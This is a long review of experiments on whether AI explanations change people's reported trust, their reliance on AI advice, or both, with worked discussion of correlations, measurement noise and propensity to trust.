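Researchers have to measure reported trust and behaviour in the same experiment to find out whether explanations affect them differently. In *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System*, 40 people used a public transport assistant in virtual reality. Everyone tried two of its features, a trip planner and a connection request, but only one group received explanations. Explanations significantly raised explicit trust, as reported on a questionnaire, but not implicit trust. Propensity to trust also predicted only explicit trust.

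The researchers conclude that the two kinds of trust "do not necessarily coincide", and the evidence supports little more than that. If each group had 20 people, a difference between them would need a Cohen's *d* of about 0.64 to be statistically significant. An effect of 0.7 on the questionnaire would then be significant, while a nearly equal effect of 0.6 on behaviour would not. An experiment this small would also miss a true effect of 0.5 about two times in three. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that explanations improved people's opinion of the assistant, but weak evidence that they left behaviour unchanged.

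### A classifier that people rated lower and followed more

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found almost the reverse. Their participants imagined managing a company's social media account and judged whether tweets were offensive. Each person classified 15 tweets alone, then the same 15 again with a classifier's labels. The analysis covers 286 people.

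Each participant saw one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The worst had learned from reversed labels. Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet. The highlights were either faithful, marking the words that had most influenced the label, or random.

For reported trust, the researchers averaged all 19 items of Körber's questionnaire. For observed trust, they counted how often people gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong label, as a share of their chances to do so:

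| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust (1–5) | Correct answers given up for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on the trust people reported in the questionnaire. It had little effect on how often they followed wrong labels when they saw no highlights, but when they saw highlights, they followed the most accurate classifier's wrong labels most often. The mismatch between reported trust and behaviour over explanations appears with this classifier. People said they trusted it most when they saw no highlights, but they followed its wrong labels six times as often when they saw faithful ones. Faithful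 highlights had much less effect on how often people corrected their own mistakes by following it (32%, compared with 26% without highlights). If these figures are right, faithful highlights took away most of people's ability to tell the classifier's good advice from its bad.

These figures rest on few observations, though. The most accurate classifier made only one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so each person had at most one chance to follow a wrong label. With about 32 people in each condition, 36% is roughly 11 people and 6% is roughly 2. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and want other researchers to validate the measure.

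The result also depends on which behaviour is measured. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered reported trust, and the table shows no matching change in behaviour. But on two other measures, people who saw random highlights relied on the classifier less than people who saw no highlights. They followed it less often when it was right and they had initially been wrong (19%, compared with 33%), and they more often corrected a mistake they had initially shared with it (19%, compared with 5%).

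Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that highlights lowered trust in the accurate classifier because people expected human-like reasons and were disappointed to see words picked out on statistical grounds. Without highlights, people see nothing that contradicts this expectation. With highlights, people also felt they understood this classifier slightly less and rated it as less predictable. Körber's questionnaire includes items on both understanding and predictability, so part of the fall in reported trust may come from those items.

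To explain the behaviour, they cite a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which people agreed to a small request more readily when it came with a reason, even an empty one. Perhaps people follow a label with highlights in the same unthinking way and become critical only when a questionnaire makes them reflect. If so, random highlights should have worked about as well as faithful ones, but the figures were 17% for random highlights and 36% for faithful ones. With so few decisions, that gap may be due to chance, so the data neither support this account nor rule it out.

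### Behaviour that changed while ratings did not

In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), 380 participants imagined subletting six apartments. For each one, they set a price, saw an AI's recommendation, and then set a final price. The "AI" was a simple program that always recommended a price 10–20% above or below the participant's first price. One group saw which features had influenced the recommendation, another saw counterfactuals, and a third saw no explanation. After the last apartment, everyone filled in the Jian scale.

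| | No explanation | Feature-based | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice to raise the price | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Weight of advice to lower the price | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Jian scale (1–7) | 5.01 | 4.95 | 5.10 |

Explanations made no significant difference to questionnaire answers or, across all six apartments, to behaviour. The researchers analysed the two kinds of advice separately after plotting the results and noticing an apparent difference between them. Counterfactuals significantly increased the weight people gave to advice to lower the price (*p* = 0.02), but no other comparison with the control group was significant. One such result among several comparisons could easily be due to chance, so this experiment is only tentative evidence that explanations changed behaviour but not questionnaire answers.

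The researchers suggest loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. A higher price might leave the apartment empty, and people may have feared this too much for an explanation to persuade them. But people who saw no explanation gave exactly the same weight to both kinds of advice. A fear that strong should have made them resist higher prices too. Perhaps the reasons for lowering a price were more convincing.

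*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that behaviour can change without a change in reported trust. The researchers asked 218 people to judge how suitable six applicants were for a job in insurance and finance. Everyone saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score between 0% and 100%. For three applicants, the score matched a benchmark the researchers had set with help from graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low. People then gave each applicant their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the algorithm's.

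Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one chart showed English as a weakness for an applicant whose CV described fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to spot such contradictions and reject the score.

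People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't see them. The charts made no clear difference when the scores were accurate. The researchers had not planned this analysis in detail, but they had noted before the experiment that explanations might convince people more than inform them.

Participants answered "How much do you trust the algorithm?" after every applicant, and their answers had almost no correlation with whether they saw explanations (−0.04). Given the sample size, explanations are unlikely to have raised reported trust by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. People did report less trust after inaccurate scores (2.53 out of 5) than after accurate ones (2.97), so the question could detect other differences. A five-item trust scale, which people completed after each set of three applicants, showed the same pattern.

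A test based on the published correlations also shows that explanations affected behaviour more than they affected reported trust, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (*p* < 0.01). This holds for all six applicants together and for the three with inaccurate scores. Comparing the two effects directly gives stronger evidence of a mismatch than finding a significant effect on one measure and not on the other. The effect on behaviour was still small, with a correlation of 0.17 between seeing an explanation and staying close to the inaccurate scores.

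### Both measures, or neither

Explanations sometimes raise both reported trust and reliance on the system. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) tested a system that offered hints based on the user's facial expression. People who learned why they were getting a hint reported much more trust (*d* = 1.29) and accepted more of the hints. Because the system was explaining an offer of help, people may have found the hints less puzzling as well as more trustworthy.

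In other experiments, explanations change neither reported trust nor behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked factual claims with the help of a language model. For each claim, the model gave a verdict and its certainty, and people chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and its certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on.

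People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the bare sentence, and reported using them in their decisions about 60% of the time, compared with 34% for the bare sentence. Yet the three groups used the model's verdict about equally often, and their trust ratings did not differ. Explanations also did not make people more or less likely to accept wrong verdicts.

Explanations did change how people reached their decisions. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. People seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the reading. This is arguably a sign of reliance, but someone who recorded only the final decisions would have missed it.

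It is also uncertain whether "trust" is the right label for what the questionnaire measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a later paper on the fact-checking experiment, interprets the same trust scales as a measure of "subjective reliance".

The experiments that measured both give these results:

| Experiment | Reported trust with explanations | Behaviour with explanations |
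|---|---|---|
| *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* | Higher | No clear change |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 97% accuracy | Lower | Faithful highlights: people followed more wrong labels |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 76% accuracy | Lower with random highlights | Random highlights: people followed fewer correct labels |
| *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* | No clear change | Counterfactuals: people gave more weight to advice to lower a price |
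| Hunsicker and colleagues | No clear change | People stayed closer to inaccurate scores |
| *I think you need help! Here's why* | Higher | People accepted more hints |
| Warren and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change in final decisions |

Only the transport study found an increase in reported trust without a clear change in behaviour, and the opposite pattern is at least as common. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations also made people switch to correct advice more often but hardly changed their trust ratings.

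### Pleasing people without informing them

An explanation can make a system seem more open or competent without helping anyone judge its advice. Reported trust might then rise while decisions stay the same, as in the transport study.

There is good evidence that explanations can please people without informing them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question language models, cites earlier experiments showing that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 versus 2.58 out of 5), but they were no more likely to find its inaccurate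 scores unexpected.

Trust ratings can rise a lot when people like an explanation. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, which used loan decisions, average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones.

A pleasing explanation may change behaviour. In Langer and colleagues' experiment, a reason that conveyed no information changed what people did. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that their charts had a similar effect, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy. If so, reported trust and ratings of the algorithm's competence should have risen, but neither did. Hunsicker and colleagues respond that they did not ask how transparent the algorithm seemed. They also suggest that people followed the scores simply because they felt they understood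 them. This fits the results better but has not been tested.

The idea that explanations in the transport study pleased participants without informing them is a conjecture. A third group given empty explanations would help to test it. If that group reported as much trust as the group given real explanations, the content of the explanations probably did not affect reported trust.

### Changing a decision without changing an attitude

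People usually rate the whole system on a questionnaire but decide one case at a time, so an explanation may change some decisions without changing the overall rating much. In the apartment experiment, only counterfactuals had an apparent effect, and only for three of the six apartments. Any accompanying change in attitude might have faded or averaged out by the time people filled in the Jian scale. The researchers point out that a single rating at the end cannot show what happened from one apartment to the next.

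Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Hunsicker and colleagues asked about trust after every applicant and still found no change. The wording may have mattered, though. They acknowledge that "the algorithm" could mean either the system in general or the score people had just seen.

The charts may also have changed what people thought of the applicants rather than what they thought of the algorithm. A chart that presents an applicant's English as a weakness gives raters a reason to mark that applicant down. A rater who accepts this reason will end up closer to the algorithm's score without trusting the algorithm any more. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that a low score may itself serve as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, and may lead them to look for weaknesses in the CV that would justify it. A chart full of weaknesses would make that search easier.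 Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could do so by asking people to rate each applicant's English and work experience separately.

The pictures in the leaf experiment may also have changed people's decisions without changing their opinion of the system, but the pictures were good evidence, whereas the charts were misleading.

People can also plan to rely on a tool more while trusting it less. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. Two redesigned versions, one with more detailed estimates and one with ranges, received the lowest average trust ratings (3.08 and 2.77, compared with 3.16 for the basic version). Yet drivers with these versions were significantly more likely to plan to rely on the tool as much as before or more. Their plans depended on how accurate they thought the tool's estimates and their own expectations had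 been, and the researchers' statistical model fitted better without the trust score. Drivers reported their trust and their plans in the same daily survey, so the two can diverge even when both are self-reported. However, these results concern planned rather than actual reliance, and the redesigned versions showed more detail or uncertainty without necessarily explaining how the tool worked.

### Explanations that people skip

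People may find a system more trustworthy because it offers explanations, even if they don't read them. *Trust Development and Explainability* (2024) tested this with 171 people who used a personalised assistant repeatedly. Participants tended to find the assistant more trustworthy when explanations were available, even if they had not opened them, but the paper describes this only as a trend.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered by accident how little participants read the AI's explanations. They asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one explanation, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The 283 people in the analysis gave their final answer within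 five seconds of seeing the AI's suggestion 44.8% of the time.

People were not simply careless, since those who answered quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer, if not more so. The hidden instruction also came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. The results therefore show that people skip explanations for answers they already accept, but they do not show whether people ignore explanations when the AI contradicts them.

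This could lead to different results on the two measures. An end-of-session rating covers all the cases, including many in which the person barely looked at the explanation, while a switch rate covers only disagreements, when people have most reason to read it. Spillner and colleagues gave participants a trust questionnaire, but this paper reports only their behaviour, so it cannot show whether the two measures differed.

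When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, explanations in text or bar charts seemed to persuade them to switch. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text and 4.9 times as high with bar charts as with no explanation, while highlighting parts of the student's data had no clear effect. These estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for text runs from about 2 to 22). The results for text and bar charts also come from a second round of the study, which used a different AI model, so the format may not explain the whole effect.

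Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%). Either they had not read the text closely or they had found nothing in it that revealed the AI's mistakes. It is impossible to tell which from reading times, because a paragraph takes longer to read than a chart even when both contain the same information.

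### Behaviour with no room to move

If people already follow nearly all of a system's advice, an explanation can still raise their trust ratings, but it cannot make them follow much more of the advice. For example, if people follow 95% of the system's suggestions without explanations, adding explanations could raise that figure by at most 5 percentage points, and a small experiment would probably miss the change.

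This may have happened in part of *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, where counterfactuals with a range of values increased reliance only when the researchers did not hide key features of the case. People who lack the information to reach their own answer may accept the AI's answer anyway, so an explanation could hardly increase their reliance. But hiding features could also have made the explanations harder to use, so the lack of an effect alone does not prove that reliance had reached its limit.

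The tweet experiment had a different problem, because people could follow the 97% classifier's wrong label only once, so each person's score was either 0 or 1. Such a score can rise, but it cannot distinguish someone who trusts the classifier a little more from someone who trusts it completely. In the apartment experiment, the recommendation always differed from the person's estimate, and people moved about 70% of the way towards it on average. They could have moved further, so a lack of room does not explain why the feature-based explanations had no clear effect.

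Most people may have followed the assistant's suggestions even without explanations, which could explain the transport result. To check this, researchers would need to look at how the group without explanations behaved. If nearly everyone in that group already had the highest possible score for implicit trust, the experiment could not have detected an increase.

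## How closely reported trust and behaviour go together

To find out whether people who report more trust also follow more advice, researchers calculate the correlation between the two across individuals, because the average effects of explanations cannot show this. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 a person's trust rating does not help predict how often they follow the advice. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

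### A low average and a wide range

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in a machine and their dependence on it, meaning how often they used it or acted on its advice. The average correlation across people was low. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's (2023) dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, put it at 0.15 based on 14 articles, which means trust ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. The articles cover automation in general, including alarms and other decision aids, rather than AI systems that explain themselves.

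The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from only six people, and with so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. But results also varied among larger studies. The correlation was −0.22 in one study of 98 people and 0.45 in another of 72, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The average of 0.15 therefore combines quite different relationships, and a researcher can't assume it applies to any particular system.

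The correlation of 0.45 comes from *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), in which students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an automated aid. In a second experiment in the paper, with 56 students in two groups, the correlations between trust and following the aid were higher, at 0.59 and 0.67. These students received a score after every manoeuvre, so they could learn how good the aid was before they rated it. The questionnaire also included a question about whether they had followed the aid's advice, which may have encouraged them to give a trust rating that matched their behaviour. Even so, a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

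*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that trust ratings and behaviour usually correlate positively, but the strength of the correlation varies widely. It cites evidence that the correlation is stronger for more complex military systems and in unfamiliar situations.

Patton found a somewhat stronger relationship between trust and monitoring. People who trusted a machine more spent less time looking at it, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust. Researchers can record them without interrupting the task, but the average comes from only two experiments, with 35 and 6 people.

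### Why the measures can rise together and still barely correlate

Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that varied how reliable the machine was. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, although it raised trust ratings about twice as fast. This may seem to contradict the low correlation, but an invented example shows how both can be true. Four people use two leaf classifiers, one clearly better than the other, and rate their trust in each from 1 to 7:

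| | Trust in the weaker classifier | Labels followed | Trust in the better classifier | Labels followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 65% | 4 | 85% |
| Ben | 3 | 50% | 5 | 70% |
| Carla | 4 | 65% | 6 | 85% |
| Dan | 5 | 60% | 7 | 80% |
| Average | 3.5 | 60% | 5.5 | 80% |

All four people trust the better classifier more and follow more of its labels, so average trust and the average number of labels followed are both higher for that classifier. But within either classifier, the correlation between people's trust ratings and the number of labels they follow is exactly zero. Dan gives the highest ratings but follows fewer labels than Ana, who gives the lowest.

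People differ in ways that affect only one of the measures. Dan may tend to give high ratings, while Ben may know a lot about leaves and rarely need a label. These differences are the same for both classifiers, so they cancel out when a researcher compares the classifiers, but not when the researcher compares the people.

Pooling all eight pairs of numbers would give a correlation of 0.57, because the pooled data include the difference between the classifiers. Correlations from studies that mix good and bad systems therefore can't be compared with those from studies in which everyone used the same system.

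Experiments on explanations also compare conditions. An explanation can raise both average trust and average reliance even when the correlation between the two across people is near zero, so a rise in both averages doesn't show that the people who trusted the system most relied on it most.

Trust and behaviour do not always move together across levels of reliability, either. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, first alone and then with an automated aid's answer. The analysis covers 80 people, who each judged 300 images. For half of the people, the aid improved in steps from 50% to 100% correct, and for the other half it declined from 100% to 50%. All of them rated their trust in the aid after every ten images.

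Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, but the switch rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 images in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 3 in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

People may have switched to the better aid's answers more often without noticing that it was better. An aid that is always right contradicts people only when they are wrong, and in those cases they were probably often guessing because the squares were so evenly mixed. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many of their correct answers, and they may have been surer of those. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing, which would also explain why their trust did not change.

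Other studies have found a similar mismatch when systems make errors. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies on risky decisions, reports that people who came to trust a system less did not consistently rely on it less.

### Who will graduate?

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about AI advice with explanations. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, they saw grades, family background and information about tuition payments, and judged whether the student would graduate or drop out.

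A simulated AI also gave a prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15. About half of the participants saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts most in line with the prediction. Independently of this, about half saw the prediction straight away (the one-step version), while the others gave their own answer first (the two-step version). Participants learned only at the end whether their decisions were right.

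Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 on a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues had left out the items on understandability, which avoids one problem with trust questionnaires in research on explanations. Average trust was 3.22. Participants' final answers agreed with the AI 73% of the time, and those in the two-step version switched to its answer 35% of the time when they had initially disagreed with it.

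| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust and agreement rate | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Reported trust and switch rate | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Agreement rate and switch rate | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

People who reported more trust tended to follow the AI more, but reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in either kind of behaviour. Spillner and colleagues point out that researchers usually want a correlation above 0.5 or 0.7 before accepting that two instruments measure the same thing. They conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct.

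The correlation of 0.70 between the two behavioural measures is partly a result of how they are calculated. Every switch to the AI's answer also counts as a case of final agreement, so the two rates would be correlated even if people switched at random. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two measures capture the same tendency.

Some characteristics affected only what people said. People who felt they knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI but did not measurably differ in how often they followed it. Differences like this lower the correlation between reported trust and behaviour.

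### When answering first changes the result

The effect of explanations on reported trust depended on when people saw the AI's prediction:

| Average trust (1–5) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One-step version | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step version | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Trust was 0.16 points lower with explanations in the one-step version and 0.14 points higher in the two-step version, which asked for a first answer. Explanations had no significant effect overall, but their effect differed significantly between the two versions. Two research teams could therefore test the same explanation with the same questionnaire and get opposite results because only one asked for a first answer.

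A person who has already thought about a student can compare the AI's reasons with their own. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who found the data easy to assess trusted the AI more because its prediction and explanation confirmed their reasoning. They offer this to explain why people who knew more about the subject reported more trust in the two-step version, and it could also explain the effect of the explanations.

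The two-step version also increased overtrust, raising the odds that people agreed with a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6. This was surprising because in an earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people followed wrong advice less often if they had to answer first. Perhaps people who had already put effort into a case were more open to a second opinion. But the AI made only four mistakes, and every participant saw the same four, so the result may depend on those particular students. Agreement with a wrong prediction also includes cases where the person had made the same mistake alone.

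If the effect is real, measuring a switch rate may change both how much people trust the system and how often they follow its mistakes, because it requires asking them for a first answer.

### How much of the gap is noise

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. This is called attenuation, and its size depends on the reliability of each measure, the share of the variation in its scores that is not due to chance:

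observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behavioural measure)

Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the agreement rate has one of 0.6. The square root of 0.9 × 0.6 is about 0.73, so an observed correlation of 0.25 implies a true one of 0.25 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.34. Trust would then account for about 12% of the variation in behaviour instead of 6%. With the same correction, the confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.48.

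The reliability of 0.6 is an assumption, and it may be too high for an agreement rate based on 15 cases. If every participant had had the same 73% chance of agreeing with each prediction, luck alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was only slightly larger, at 12.5 points. On this calculation, luck would account for about 83% of the variance, and the reliability would be 0.17.

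The true reliability must be higher than that, because some students' outcomes were surely easier to predict than others. When the chance of agreement varies from case to case, luck creates less spread in people's totals. But even a reliability of 0.17 would raise the correlation only to 0.64, leaving almost 60% of the variation unexplained. The correlation would get close to 0.9 only if one also took the top of the confidence interval. Noise may therefore explain a good part of the gap in this experiment, and perhaps in others with few cases, but probably not all of it.

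### One rating for many decisions

People rated their trust in the AI as a whole but decided whether to accept its predictions one student at a time. Suppose two people give the AI the same trust rating. One accepts all 15 predictions, an agreement rate of 100%. The other spots the four mistakes and accepts the remaining 11, a rate of 73%. The better people are at judging individual predictions, the less their agreement rate depends on their general opinion of the system.

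**Restricted range** also lowers correlations. Height would poorly predict success at basketball among players who were all about two metres tall. In the student task, everyone used the same AI with the same accuracy, so they had less reason to differ in their opinions of it than if some had used an excellent system and others a useless one. If trust ratings had varied twice as widely and the relationship with behaviour had otherwise stayed the same, a correlation of 0.25 would have become about 0.46. An experiment with several systems would produce a wider range, but its correlation would partly reflect differences between the systems, as in the example with Ana and Dan.

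The **match rate** also affects the agreement rate. People can agree with a system often because they already held the same opinion, as in the earlier example of two users with the same agreement rate. The agreement rate may therefore vary for reasons unrelated to trust. This cannot fully explain the low correlation, because the switch rate excludes initial matches and correlated no more strongly with trust.

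The switch rate is noisier, though. Judging by the average rates, people in the two-step version each disagreed with the AI about six times, so one extra switch would have raised a typical person's rate by about 16 percentage points. Spillner and colleagues suggest that a high match rate may also lead some people to trust the AI, because they notice that it usually agrees with them. This would strengthen the correlation between trust and agreement.

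### Handing over the mushrooms

Delegation avoids some of these problems. People hand over a case without seeing the AI's answer, so they can't judge that answer, and the score can't be inflated by cases where their own first answer already matched the AI's. If these problems were the main reason for the low correlations, delegation should correlate much more strongly with reported trust.

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, measured delegation in an experiment with 360 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. Participants practised on five mushrooms with feature-based explanations from a classifier that was about 80% accurate. Half the participants could also change a mushroom's features and watch how the prediction changed. For each of 20 new mushrooms, shown without explanations, everyone then either answered "edible"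 or "poisonous" themselves or left the decision to the classifier. They earned 15 points for a correct answer. For a wrong one, some people lost 10 points and others lost 25. They learned after each decision whether it was right.

People delegated only 35% of the decisions, and neither the type of practice nor the size of the penalty made a significant difference. They would have scored much higher by delegating more, because they were wrong on 44.8% of the mushrooms they judged themselves, while the classifier was wrong on about 20%. At those rates, delegating earned an average of 10 points per mushroom with the small penalty, compared with about 4 for deciding alone. With the large penalty, delegating earned 7 points and deciding alone lost about 3.

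Yet after the task, most people said they tended to trust the classifier. They chose one of five statements, which the researchers scored from −1 ("I distrust the model") through 0 ("I feel ignorant about the model") to 1 ("I trust the model"). Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that reported trust is fundamentally different from demonstrated trust, their term for delegation.

The two averages do not establish this. A positive trust score and a delegation rate below 50% seem to conflict only if the middle of one scale corresponds to the middle of the other, and there is no reason why it should. Someone who tends to trust the classifier might sensibly keep the mushrooms they feel sure about and hand over the rest. If they felt sure about 13 of the 20, they would delegate 35% without contradicting their rating. Converting both measures to the same range does not help, because a step of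 0.1 on a trust scale still means something different from handing over two more mushrooms. (A thermometer and a rain gauge might both read 20, but nobody would conclude that the temperature equals the rainfall.)

A more informative question is whether the people who trusted the classifier more also delegated more. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues do not report this correlation directly, but they tested whether delegation predicted trust ratings after the task, controlling for the type of practice and the size of the penalty. The result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035), but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11 in size, which means delegation accounted for about 1% of the variation in trust.

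This supports their conclusion better than the averages do. The relationship was weak even without the match rate and the judging of individual predictions, which suggests that these are not the only obstacles. But a single question with five possible answers is a crude measure of trust, so noise probably weakened the relationship here too. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so anyone who delegated had seen how well the classifier did and may have adjusted their opinion.

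### Use without trust

Even with perfect measurements, the correlation between reported trust and behaviour would probably stay well below 1, because behaviour depends on things other than trust, such as workload. If some participants find a task much more tiring than others, their behaviour will differ more than their trust ratings.

Knowledge of AI may even push reported trust and behaviour in opposite directions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood-defence project. They then talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, and decided again. More than half of the participants who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

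People who rated the chatbot as more competent were somewhat more likely to agree with it in their final decision, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 (on a similar scale to a correlation). Emotional trust, scored separately, had no clear effect on the decision. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the chatbot's competence less but were more likely to follow it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have used its advice strategically without thinking highly of it, or may have been overconfident in their ability to judge it. Participants rated their trust after making the final decision, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit that decision.

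When people choose between advisers, the relationship between reported trust and use can even be negative. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* trusted human experts more than AI but used AI more. One knew that AI makes mistakes but liked that "I can check it privately without anyone judging me".

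## What a person's propensity to trust predicts

Some people are more willing than others to trust a machine they have never used. This propensity generally predicts how much trust they later report. Its link to behaviour is weaker and harder to detect, which helps explain why the transport study found an effect of propensity and the leaf experiment did not.

### Where propensity fits in

The idea comes from research on trust between people. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model, trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. It depends partly on how able, well-meaning and honest that party seems, and partly on the person's own propensity, a general willingness to trust others. Trust then leads people to take risks, such as leaving an important task to a colleague, so propensity affects behaviour indirectly, through trust.

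Baer, Matta and colleagues (2018) give the example of an employee who has just met a new coworker. The employee has no evidence about the coworker yet, so the employee's initial trust has to come from their propensity to trust.

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review of 127 studies, also titled *Trust in automation*, divides trust in machines into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including their experience of using it. Someone may be inclined to trust machines, trust the leaf classifier less when deciding which plants to eat, and trust it more after seeing it get ten leaves right.

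A simple calculation shows why the influence of propensity should fade with experience. Suppose one person expects the classifier to be right 90% of the time and another expects 50%, and both hold their view as firmly as if they had already checked ten labels. They then update it like this:

expected accuracy = (10 × initial expectation + correct labels seen) ÷ (10 + labels seen)

Each condition of the leaf experiment had 31 leaves, including practice, and the classifier labelled 23 of them correctly. After seeing them all, the two people would expect it to be right 78% and 68% of the time, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 10. Real people don't update this neatly, and the starting weight of ten is arbitrary, but the gap shrinks under any rule that gives weight to evidence. However, it shrinks only if people find out which labels were right.

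*A trait-state model of trust propensity* (2019) followed people through career transitions and found that their propensity to trust had both a stable part and a part that changed. The changeable part is one reason to measure propensity before people use the system.

### From people in general to one kind of machine

Early scales concerned trust in people. In the 1960s, Rotter studied the general expectation that the "oral or written statements of other people can be relied upon". Later researchers measured people's propensity to trust machines. Yang and colleagues, for example, used a scale by Merritt and colleagues.

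People's propensity to trust other people overlaps only partly with their propensity to trust automated technology. Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024), in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, gave 669 people in Britain matching questionnaires on the two. The scores correlated at 0.45, so each accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Scores on the technology questionnaire were also fairly stable over a year.

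In a later session, the same people watched videos of two robots introducing themselves. The technology scale was better than the scale about humans at predicting how trustworthy people found the robots and whether they intended to use them. Participants also imagined having £10 and chose how much to send to a stranger or an unfamiliar robot, knowing that the amount would triple and that the recipient could return some of it. Both scales predicted how much they sent, but the technology scale had no clear advantage, even when the recipient was a robot. More specific wording therefore improved predictions of people's opinions but not of this hypothetical choice.

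Jessup and colleagues (2019) found that a questionnaire's wording could also affect how well it predicts behaviour. They replaced the word "technology" in a scale with "automated agent". Fifty-five people filled in the original scale, the reworded one and a third questionnaire, then played a betting game with a small robot as their partner. Only the reworded scale significantly predicted both how trustworthy they found the robot and how they bet. The sample is too small to establish that the reworded scale is much better than the others, but the result fits the general finding that specific questions predict specific behaviour better than broad questions do.

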